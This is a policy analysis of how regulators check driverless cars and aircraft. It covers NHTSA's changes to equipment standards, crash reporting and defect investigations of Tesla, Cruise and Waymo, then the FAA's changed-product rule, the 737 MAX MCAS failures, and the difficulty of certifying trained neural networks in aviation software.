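NHTSA's argument is strongest for the gear display. The agency explains in *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) that the display exists to keep drivers from choosing the wrong gear and hitting something. In a car that only software can drive, the software selects the gear without needing a display, so showing the gear to passengers prevents no mistakes. NHTSA expects that companies would apply for exemptions rather than install the display, so keeping the rule would mostly create paperwork.

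The agency compared such requirements to the appendix and wisdom teeth, which once had a use and can now cause harm (Federal Register, 2026). It argued that detailed hardware rules make companies design for a test procedure rather than for safety.

The wipers are a harder case because a camera mounted behind the windscreen needs it to be clear, even if a passenger doesn't. In a March report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) described the planned change as covering vehicles without manual controls that also have no outward-facing cameras or sensors behind the windscreen. The agency's July summary of the proposal mentions only the absence of manual controls. If the final rule lacked the other condition, a company could build a car whose software relies on cameras behind a windscreen that no standard requires it to keep clear. Most companies would have good reason to keep it clear anyway, but the example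 shows that a requirement written for human drivers can still matter in a car that drives itself.

The brake proposal would be harmless if it only replaced one way of pressing the brakes with another. In the press release announcing it, *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, NHTSA acknowledges that the update only ensures that the vehicle can physically stop when commanded. The agency is developing requirements for real-world driving separately, and it notes that it can still investigate unsafe driving systems and oversee recalls.

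### The case against changing the equipment rules first

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, has for years called for a federal "vision test" that a driverless car would have to pass before sale, showing that it can detect and respond to what is around it. The underlying argument is that federal standards provided only part of the protection, and driver licensing provided the rest. NHTSA is deleting requirements because no human will drive these vehicles, but it has not yet introduced a way to check the systems that will drive them.

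NHTSA can fairly answer that such a standard is difficult to write. The law requires objective tests whose results another laboratory can reproduce. A crash test can measure how far a dummy's chest compresses, but good driving depends on countless combinations of traffic, weather and other people's behaviour. A handful of published scenarios would be objective, but a company could train its system to handle exactly those. The March report to Congress describes research on simulation, closed-course tests and ways of choosing relevant scenarios, and the agency was still finishing its introductory research into the AI techniques that driving systems use. The United States voted in June 2026 for a global regulation on automated driving, but NHTSA would need its own rulemaking to apply it at home.

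The difficulty explains the delay, but the order of the changes still carries a risk. NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it has updated the equipment standards. Exemptions are a poor way to check driving, because the need for one depends on equipment such as pedals. But the exemption process is the only federal one that requires a company to describe its driving system, answer questions about it and accept conditions on its use before carrying paying passengers. Removing the need for exemptions would let vehicles like Zoox's enter service sooner, but it would also remove that scrutiny.

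How much it matters if Zoox skips exemption review depends on how useful that review was. Most of the robotaxi business never went through it, because Waymo dominates the market, as TTNews' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* notes, and Waymo's current fleet doesn't need an exemption. On that view, NHTSA would only be treating Zoox as it already treats Waymo. A critic could reply that it would be sounder to examine both companies than to drop the stricter treatment.

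The limit on the number of vehicles may be the greater loss. Suppose a driving system has a fault that causes one serious crash in every 10 million miles, and each vehicle covers 50,000 miles a year. A fleet of 2,500 would have about 12 such crashes a year, and a fleet of 100,000 would have 500. A limit reduces the harm done before someone finds the fault, though it doesn't help find it.

If NHTSA finishes the equipment changes before it has a driving standard, a company could certify a vehicle like Zoox's and build as many as it wanted without federal regulators asking how it drives until the vehicles were on the road. NHTSA could avoid this by finishing a driving standard first, or by keeping some limits and reporting conditions for vehicles without manual controls until it has one.

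## How driving faults are found after the vehicles are on the road

No federal standard includes a test of how an ADS drives, so most of the checking happens after its vehicles are on public roads. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA within five working days and fix it free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate on its own initiative and order a recall, though companies usually agree to a recall before NHTSA orders one. These duties cover software as well as parts, because NHTSA treats driving systems as "motor vehicle equipment" under the Safety Act.

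They also cover driver assistance. A "Level 2" system can steer, accelerate and brake at the same time, but a human has to watch the road throughout and remains responsible. With an ADS of the kind used in robotaxis, nobody in the car has to watch. In the investigations described here, Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) are both driver assistance, despite FSD's name. Waymo and General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, put ADS vehicles on the road.

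### What companies have to report

Since 2021, NHTSA has required named companies to report certain crashes under a Standing General Order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies if the vehicle's automated driving or driver-assistance system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended.

| Worst outcome of the crash | ADS | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
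|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Within five days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
| Smaller damage, if the ADS vehicle crashed alone or struck something | Monthly | No report |

The deadlines run from the day a company hears of a crash, even if it hears from a news story or an unproven claim. Late or untruthful reporting can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day. Earlier versions of the order gave companies one day to report serious crashes. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* concluded that the 2025 changes kept the order's basic structure but significantly eased some of the reporting requirements.

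In a 2026 notice, NHTSA called these crashes a primary source of information about potential defects, but they are an incomplete one. The order doesn't require companies to report the miles they drive, so the reports alone can't give a crash rate. It also doesn't cover a car that runs a red light and hits nothing. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in its intended conditions, and the narrative of what happened. Outsiders would need those fields most to connect a crash with a driving fault. NHTSA has also found that companies sometimes labelled driver assistance as an automated driving system, or the reverse.

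### From a report to a defect

NHTSA's defects office usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which it collects incidents and questions the company. If the concern remains, the office upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, in which it studies crashes more closely and sometimes tests vehicles itself. The company may recall the vehicles at any stage. If problems continue after the recall, NHTSA can open a recall query to find out whether the remedy worked.

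The legal test is whether a defect poses an "unreasonable risk" to safety. In 1975 a federal appeals court considered General Motors pickup wheels that had broken, often on overloaded trucks. It held that a vehicle has a defect if a significant number of failures occur in normal operation, including failures from misuse the maker could have foreseen. The government did not have to identify what was wrong with the metal. This helps NHTSA with driving software that uses neural networks, because the agency need not explain why a network misread a scene.

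The regulator still has to show that the failures are significant and the risk unreasonable, which is harder for driving software than for a wheel. An engineer can compare a cracked wheel with its drawing and divide the number of failures by the number of wheels sold. Driving software has no equivalent drawing that shows correct driving in every situation, and its faults may appear only in particular situations. A useful failure rate divides the failures by the number of times the software encountered that situation, which often only the company can estimate.

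Suppose a fleet of robotaxis meets 5,000 stopped school buses in one term and illegally passes 20 of them, or 0.4%. If human drivers in the same city illegally passed 1% of the stopped buses they met, the robotaxis would have the better record but would still have broken the law 20 times near children. Whether the risk is unreasonable depends on whether NHTSA compares the software with the law, a careful driver or an average driver.

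When a crash involves driver assistance, NHTSA also has to separate the system's part in it from the human's. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) describes a case in which the driver had taken over. Some investigations end without a recall. NHTSA opened an evaluation of 695,000 Teslas in 2022 over unexpected slowing and closed it in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

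### Tesla's driver assistance

The Autopilot investigation began on 13 August 2021, after 11 incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. NHTSA upgraded it in June 2022 and eventually reviewed 956 crashes. In NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the document closing the case, investigators set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. That left 467:

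- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path.
- In 145, the car left the road after losing grip, for example in the wet.
- In 111, the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering without meaning to, and the car left the road.

Thirteen of the frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. To find out whether an attentive driver could have avoided the frontal crashes, investigators measured how long each hazard had been visible. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact. In a separate set of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. NHTSA also tested rival systems and found Tesla an outlier because it combined weak checks on the driver's attention with a system that let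 the driver hand over a lot of control.

This investigation is a good model for establishing such a defect. The investigators showed that the same avoidable crash kept happening and that other companies had designed against it. They did not rely on a crash rate, which gaps in Tesla's data made uncertain.

Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 vehicles on 12 December 2023, more than two years and three months after the investigation opened. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the company conceded that its controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent and added checks on the driver.

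NHTSA closed the case on 25 April 2024 and opened a recall query the same day. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites preliminary tests of updated cars and 20 crashes that happened after the remedy. Part of the remedy also took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 vehicles, almost 99%, had received the update by January 2026. That rate is very high for a recall, but it doesn't measure whether drivers pay more attention.

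A test before sale could plausibly have caught this defect. NHTSA's comparison with rival systems could have been done with cars and drivers before anyone crashed, and a tester could have measured how long a driver could look away before Autopilot responded. The test would not have shown how many people would crash. The fault lay mainly in alerts and controls that Tesla's engineers had designed, so this case is only indirect evidence about learned behaviour.

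FSD raises the issue of learned behaviour more directly, because it relies on cameras alone to see the road. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 into four crashes in poor visibility. When it upgraded the investigation on 18 March 2026, it was examining nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. In the crashes reviewed, the system did not detect that glare or something in the air had impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

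Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 about seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to its detection of poor visibility the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla how far away its system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, and which kinds of poor visibility it cannot recognise at all (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). Tesla had begun moving to cameras alone in mid-2021. A regulator with a driving test could have asked for those figures before the change reached customers, and tests on a track with artificial fog and a stationary car would have produced many of them. Of all the faults discussed here, this one seems the most likely to have shown up in a test before sale.

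A third investigation concerns traffic law. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), which opened it that October, lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most involved running red lights or driving into an opposing lane. Several happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. A general test of traffic lights could easily have missed a problem at one unusual junction. Because FSD is driver assistance, NHTSA is concentrating on whether drivers had enough warning and time to intervene, whereas for an ADS the only issue would be that it ran the light.

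### Cruise's pedestrian crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and was programmed to pull over after one.

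California's Department of Motor Vehicles acted before NHTSA did, suspending Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. On 7 November Cruise filed a recall of 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a collision. The Standing General Order relies on companies to describe their own crashes, and Cruise's early reports to NHTSA had left out the most important fact, the dragging. Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. Two months later it admitted to filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine.

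A test of driving on ordinary roads would almost certainly have missed the fault. In its recall report, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles, so a trial of one million miles would have had about a 1% to 10% chance of encountering one. A tester would also have been unlikely to think of the exact sequence, in which one car throws a pedestrian under another. But testers could have put a dummy partly under a stopped car and checked whether the software moved off. This would have been cheap to stage, and it would have tested the general ability to detect whether someone is in danger before the car moves.

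### Waymo's recalls

Waymo has recalled its software several times because of how it drives. The recall it filed in May 2025 covered 1,212 vehicles whose software could cause them to hit roadway barriers (NHTSA, *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier*). According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the fault affected only software released before 7 November 2024, so Waymo had replaced that software six months before filing.

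NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after news video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going round a stopped school bus with its stop arm out. Waymo was then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before. There was no collision, so NHTSA's General Order would not have required a report.

By early December the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases of Waymo vehicles driving past stopped school buses. According to The Robot Report, one happened moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, and five happened after Waymo had assured the district of a fix. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at school times, as the district had requested, and whether it planned a recall. Shepardson (2025) reported in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving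 Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* that the company had decided to file a recall and believed that updates made by 17 November had meaningfully improved performance.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles that could stop for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing and its stop arm was still out. Waymo linked the fault to software released from 20 August 2025.

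The incidents continued. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates accidents, is examining cases in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. On 6 November NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the November 2025 fix, though the query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, according to the blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Both statements could be true if a later update worked.

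Other faults followed in 2026. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, Waymo reported that its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. In June, it recalled 3,871 vehicles that could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. According to NHTSA, Waymo was still developing a remedy and restricted freeway driving in the meantime.

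The problem came back, so Waymo had evidently returned to freeways. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported on 30 November that the company had counted eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, without injuries. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company then withdrew from freeways nationwide. The new recall covers all 4,488 of its vehicles. A second recall covers the same vehicles because some did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

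| Behaviour | Would a test before service plausibly have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Hitting roadway barriers | Yes, with common types of barrier on a track |
| Setting off past a stopped school bus | Yes, but only by testing the August 2025 software |
| Driving into a flooded lane | Partly, since depth is hard to judge and to vary |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | Probably, for common layouts of cones and signs |
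| Moving off against police hand signals | Probably, for standard gestures |

These answers benefit from hindsight, since it's easy to design a test for a known fault. Still, an examiner could have listed stopped school buses, roadworks and traffic police in advance. NHTSA is researching track tests that mix virtual objects with real ones, which could make such scenes easier to stage. The school bus row also shows that a test can't detect a fault introduced by a later software release, so even if Waymo's software had passed a test years earlier, that would not have ruled out this fault.

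It is also unclear how much of this behaviour was learned. Waymo's school bus report mentions features designed to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, which sounds more like an engineering decision than something learned from data. Recall reports describe what the car did, but rarely which part of the software caused it. The danger to people at the roadside is the same either way, but the cause affects the remedy. Engineers can rewrite a rule, but they have to retrain a learned model without being sure what else will change.

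### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

Waymo has a good overall record despite the recalls. The company says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers's article about the recalls. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They found 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than in a human benchmark based on police-reported crashes in the same areas.

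Insurance data support the same conclusion. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues counted liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injury, while human drivers would have had about 78 and 26. Comparing Waymo only with people driving recent car models barely narrowed the gap. The insurer Swiss Re supplied the benchmark, and Waymo staff were among the authors. An operator has less room to define claims in its own favour than company crash counts, but claims data leave out crashes for which nobody claimed.

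With margins this large, Waymo's cars very probably cause injuries less often than human drivers do on the same streets. The evidence on deaths is weaker. In the United States, roughly one person dies in a crash for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than this. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025. At its pace that autumn, it would have reached about 240 million by the end of November 2026, and its fleet has grown since. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, has long argued that it is too early to draw conclusions about deaths. Waymo's mileage total also combines many software versions, some with faults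 that others lacked.

Averages can also hide a weakness in one situation, as they did for the invented image reader. A car that drives past a school bus without hitting a child adds nothing to a crash count. Waymo could have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and still drive worse than they do around school buses or in closed lanes.

Comparisons for driver assistance are much weaker, because the results depend on both the human and the software. Tesla's published rates usually count crashes in which airbags or similar devices fired, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. Tesla also doesn't learn of every crash, since a damaged antenna or poor signal can prevent the car from reporting one. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA that, citing a Reuters investigation, called Tesla's evidence that FSD is far safer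 than human driving weak and misleading. These problems don't show that FSD is more dangerous than an unaided driver, but they mean Tesla's figures can't establish whether it is safer.

Waymo's record shows that a careful company can put a good driving system on the road without a federal driving test, but it is weaker evidence about the federal rules. Cruise operated in San Francisco under the same federal standards and reporting order, and the rules did not distinguish between the two companies before the crash. California had given both permits. A fair test of the rules would need the crash rates of every operator that entered under them, including those that later withdrew, but most operators have driven too few miles for a meaningful rate.

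## How aircraft changes inherit an earlier approval, and where learned software stands

Unlike a carmaker, an aircraft maker needs federal approval before its product enters service. Many airliners on sale today are changed versions of older designs, and for those the FAA looks mainly at what has changed. The rest of the aircraft keeps the approval it already had.

### Type certificates and how companies change them

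Each type certificate has a certification basis, which lists the safety requirements the design had to meet and the version of each. The FAA keeps amending its requirements, so two aircraft built in the same year may meet different versions of the same requirement.

A company that holds a type certificate usually applies for an amended type certificate to make a major change to the design. Any other company, such as one that fits new cockpit electronics to another maker's aircraft, applies for a supplemental type certificate, which covers only the modification and its effects.

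Boeing's 737 shows how much a design can change through amendments to one certificate. The FAA certified the first version in 1967. In 2017 it added the 737 MAX 8 to the same certificate, by which time Boeing had replaced the wings, the engines and most of the cockpit displays. Comoglio (2026) reported in *FAA Clears Boeing 737 MAX 10 Certification After FMS Review* that certification of another version, the MAX 10, resumed after the FAA decided that an anomaly in the flight management system was not a safety risk. The 737s resemble a chain of 510(k) predicates, except that a single company made them all.

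### The changed product rule, step by step

The changed product rule consists of two federal regulations, 14 CFR 21.19 and 21.101. Its purpose, according to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024), is to bring the latest requirements into a changed aircraft as far as is practicable. The maker proposes an answer at each step, and the FAA accepts or rejects it:

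1. Is the change substantial? It is if the change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA would need a "substantially complete investigation" of whether the aircraft complies. The maker must then apply for a new type certificate, and the whole aircraft has to meet current requirements.
2. If not, is the change significant? It is if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its original certification no longer hold. A change that is not significant can meet the older requirements in the existing certification basis.
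3. Which areas does a significant change affect? The changed parts, and everything they affect, must meet the requirements in force when the maker applied. Unaffected areas can keep the older ones.
4. Does an exception apply? Even an affected area can meet an older version of a requirement if the newer one would not contribute materially to safety, or would be impractical.

Suppose a company certified an airliner in 1990 and now wants to replace its dials with integrated screens. The FAA's advisory circular on the rule, AC 21.101-1B, lists such a comprehensive flight deck upgrade as a significant change. The screens and whatever they affect, such as the wiring and the alerts they display, must therefore meet current requirements. The wings and landing gear can keep their 1990 requirements. If the current rule on alerts would force the company to rebuild an overhead panel at great cost for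 little benefit, it can ask for an exception.

The finished aircraft would be partly a 1990 design and partly a modern one. This is stricter than the FDA's approach, which lets a device match a predicate of any age. But the aircraft's safety depends on someone having correctly identified the areas the change affects.

### Special conditions as a novelty test

"Substantial" and "significant" describe how much of an aircraft has changed, so they don't help with a new kind of feature that no existing requirement fits. For such a "novel or unusual design feature", the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra requirements for that feature on that aircraft.

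Special conditions are often mundane. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026) for several Textron business jets concern emergency lighting that runs on rechargeable lithium batteries. Another set, listed by ARSA (2026), the trade association for aircraft repair stations, covers a Honeywell modification to the Boeing 757-200 that gives outside networks access to previously isolated electronic systems. The original standards did not anticipate this danger.

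The issue paper is a less formal tool in which the FAA and a company record an unusual certification question and agree how to settle it. An issue paper can lead to special conditions or establish what evidence will satisfy an existing requirement.

A device that fails the FDA's novelty test loses access to 510(k), whereas an aircraft with a novel feature stays on its approval route and the FAA adds requirements for the feature. Finding a feature novel is therefore much less drastic for both the applicant and the FAA. The FAA's approach still requires someone at the agency to know that the feature exists and what it does, which did not happen with the 737 MAX.

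### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted further forward and higher. When the nose points steeply up, the engine housings generate extra lift, which makes the control column easier to pull back as the aircraft approaches a stall. Federal standards don't allow that. To comply, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

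MCAS followed fixed rules written by Boeing's engineers and had no learned behaviour. If the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser by a set amount. An engineer with the specification could have predicted exactly how MCAS would respond to a false sensor reading. The case is therefore evidence about approval by inheritance, and only indirectly about machine learning.

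On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX 8 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX 8 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a single sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to counter it. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the FAA did not let it return to service until November 2020.

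### How MCAS escaped full review

The proof that the FAA expects for a system depends on what its failure could do. Companies assign each possible failure to a category, and the guidance attaches a tolerable probability and a level of rigour for software to each one:

| Worst effect of the failure | Tolerable probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |
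| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| None | No limit | E |

Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". According to the Indonesian accident investigators' final report (2019), this meant Boeing did not have to do the more detailed failure analyses required for more severe ratings, and MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, though the aircraft had two. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out this design, because guidance did not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe.

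The rating was based on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without simulating the false sensor reading that would move it in practice. On the accident flights, the same bad reading also shook the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. The pilots had to find the stabiliser problem among several alarms, a situation Boeing had not tested.

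The design also changed late. MCAS originally worked only at high speed, needed both a steep angle and a high g-force, and could move the stabiliser by up to about 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Without the g-force condition, one faulty angle sensor was enough to activate it, but Boeing kept the "major" rating.

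The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight test staff knew about the increase, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of the speed trim system, an existing 737 function that also moves the stabiliser, so FAA engineers gave it little attention.

Earlier systems had moved the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, whereas MCAS moved it to change how the control column felt. In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, thought that FAA staff would probably have required an issue paper if they had fully understood this difference. The panel thought the paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the pilots' other main control over pitch. It also found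 that nobody had submitted an assessment of MCAS as one complete function, and its description was spread over many documents.

### Inheritance, disclosure and delegation

Inheritance explains part of this. The changed product rule let the FAA approve the MAX with an alerting system that did not meet all current requirements, because Boeing had obtained an exception on grounds of cost. A newer system might have helped the pilots sort out the alarms, though nobody can be sure it would have saved either aircraft. MCAS also looked like part of an approved design because it resembled the speed trim system. Treating it as one was a mistake similar to reading "same technology" broadly in a 510(k). Both functions moved the same surface, but they had different purposes and different consequences if they went wrong.

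Other failures had little to do with the rule. A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing staff had discussed in 2013 how to describe MCAS, fearing that calling it a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, and that Boeing had not told the FAA. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training requirements. A jury later acquitted the only pilot charged.

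Delegation made such gaps harder to catch. The FAA lets employees of approved companies do much of the certification work on its behalf. In 2015, one of these employees at Boeing asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The House committee found cases in which such concerns never reached the FAA.

A new type certificate would have prevented the exception for the alerting system. It would not have made Boeing disclose the simulator result, and a new design could just as easily have relied on a wrong estimate of how fast pilots react. Boeing's 787 suggests that a full review can also fail if the reviewers accept a wrong assumption. The 787 was an entirely new aircraft, and the FAA had written special conditions for its lithium-ion batteries, but two battery failures grounded the fleet in January 2013. The NTSB traced the problem partly to unjustified assumptions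 in Boeing's safety assessment.

The MCAS case best supports a fairly narrow lesson about approval by comparison. The FAA had a novelty test that could have caught MCAS, but the test depended on a description from the company under review, which had reasons to make the function sound familiar.

### What Congress and the FAA have changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires companies to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including how any system works that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, as MCAS could. The act also limited inheritance by barring the FAA from certifying airliners without a modern alerting system after December 2022. Congress later relaxed that deadline for the MAX 7 and MAX 10 in return for other improvements.

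Section 117 required the FAA to work with foreign authorities on the changed product rule and to re-examine the assumptions behind amended certificates. The FAA set up its advisory committee in April 2024. That December the committee delivered 14 recommendations, written mainly by its industry members. A longer set followed in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026), dated 8 July. Both reports are only advice, so five and a half years after the act the FAA was still collecting suggestions on how to define the rule's main terms.

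The FAA now judges whether a change is substantial by looking at the proposed change itself, so a maker can move far from the original design through a series of modest changes. The committee's most important recommendation is that the FAA instead compare the finished aircraft with a "reference type design", using several measurable criteria. This would limit drift, as comparing each medical device with the first in its chain would. The limit would be weaker than it sounds, because the committee also wants to let makers add a newer reference design to an existing certificate and, in some cases, exceed the thresholds if they can justify it.

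Other recommendations respond more directly to MCAS. Companies would have to review which areas a change affects throughout a project, including the flight deck, the crew's performance and safety-critical information. If they did this properly, raising the MCAS limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees would lead them to reassess what the system affects. The addendum also recommends a process for public notice and comment on exceptions that makers obtain because compliance is impractical.

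Some of the changes could loosen the rule. The foreign authorities warned that the committee's first definition of a "product level change" might lead to fewer changes being found significant, and the committee simplified it. The committee also wants to stop later amendments to the requirements from influencing whether a change is significant, because it thinks significance should depend on what the maker has done to the aircraft. But the current guidance treats a change as more important if the requirements have changed since the original design. Without that consideration, makers might find it easier to keep an old design under its old requirements.

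The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since 26 September 2024, covers how companies analyse failures. It replaces criteria from 1970, when aircraft systems were much more separate, with consistent standards for flight controls, engines and other systems. It also limits the chance of a catastrophe caused by two failures, one of which may have gone undetected for several flights. Most of the work behind the rule predates the MAX, since an advisory group had recommended consistent criteria by 2010. The rule would not necessarily have stopped MCAS, because its strictest requirements apply to failures the company has already classed as catastrophic.

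On 26 June 2026 the FAA proposed rule changes that would reduce the number of special conditions, exemptions and similar findings companies need. According to AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*, it would write the ones it issues most often into the general standards. NATA's *FAA Proposes Updates to Transport Airplane Certification Standards* (2026) mentions cabin layouts, evacuation, signs and security. The FAA (2026) expects the proposal to cut costs while maintaining or improving safety, and has extended the comment period. A separate FAA proposal would turn its special conditions on cybersecurity into a general rule.

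Such changes should do little harm where the FAA has written nearly identical conditions many times and knows what works. A battery or a network connection stops being novel once there is a settled way of dealing with it. The FAA would keep the power to write special conditions for features that are still new, such as trained neural networks.

### Why the usual software method does not fit a trained network

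The main standard for approving airline software is DO-178C. Engineers start with written requirements for the system, break them down into detailed requirements for the software, and write code to meet them. Every piece of code must trace back to a requirement, and every requirement must have tests. The amount of work depends on the software level, with 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

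At levels A to C, engineers also measure structural coverage, meaning how much of the code their tests have run. If no test has reached a piece of code, either a test is missing or the code does something that nobody asked for.

Engineers cannot trace written requirements into a neural network, because nobody can say which requirement is served by an individual weight, one of the numbers that training sets. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain this in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

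Code coverage is almost meaningless for a neural network. Rule-based software that watches for other aircraft through a camera might have one branch for nearby objects and another for fast-approaching ones. A test that used only empty sky would leave both branches unused, and engineers would see that they were untested. A neural network runs the same code whether the image shows a Cessna, a bird or empty sky, so one photograph of empty sky could give 100% coverage without showing whether the network can find a Cessna.

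Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on an aircraft's limited hardware, which can slightly change its behaviour. In *Technical Discipline*, a page on its machine-learning research, the FAA accepts that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

The mismatch is smaller for less critical software. At level D, DO-178C does not require structural coverage or a trace through the most detailed requirements. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, a talk in NASA's archive, presents a way to build a network that meets all of the existing objectives at levels C and D. It remains an open question whether meeting those objectives, which were devised for code that people wrote, provides the right evidence about a network.

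Aviation's strict demand for traceability has the useful side effect of making a learned function's novelty hard to overlook, provided that the function is important enough to be above the lowest software levels. Its makers can't meet the software standard in the ordinary way, so they have to agree on another way with the regulator. By contrast, a learned image reader can pass through 510(k) if a reviewer decides that it raises no different questions.

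### What regulators plan to require

The FAA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are each working to fill the gap.

| | FAA | EASA | SAE/EUROCAE draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Agree evidence case by case, then generalise | General specifications first, then rules for each field | One industry standard for both sides of the Atlantic |
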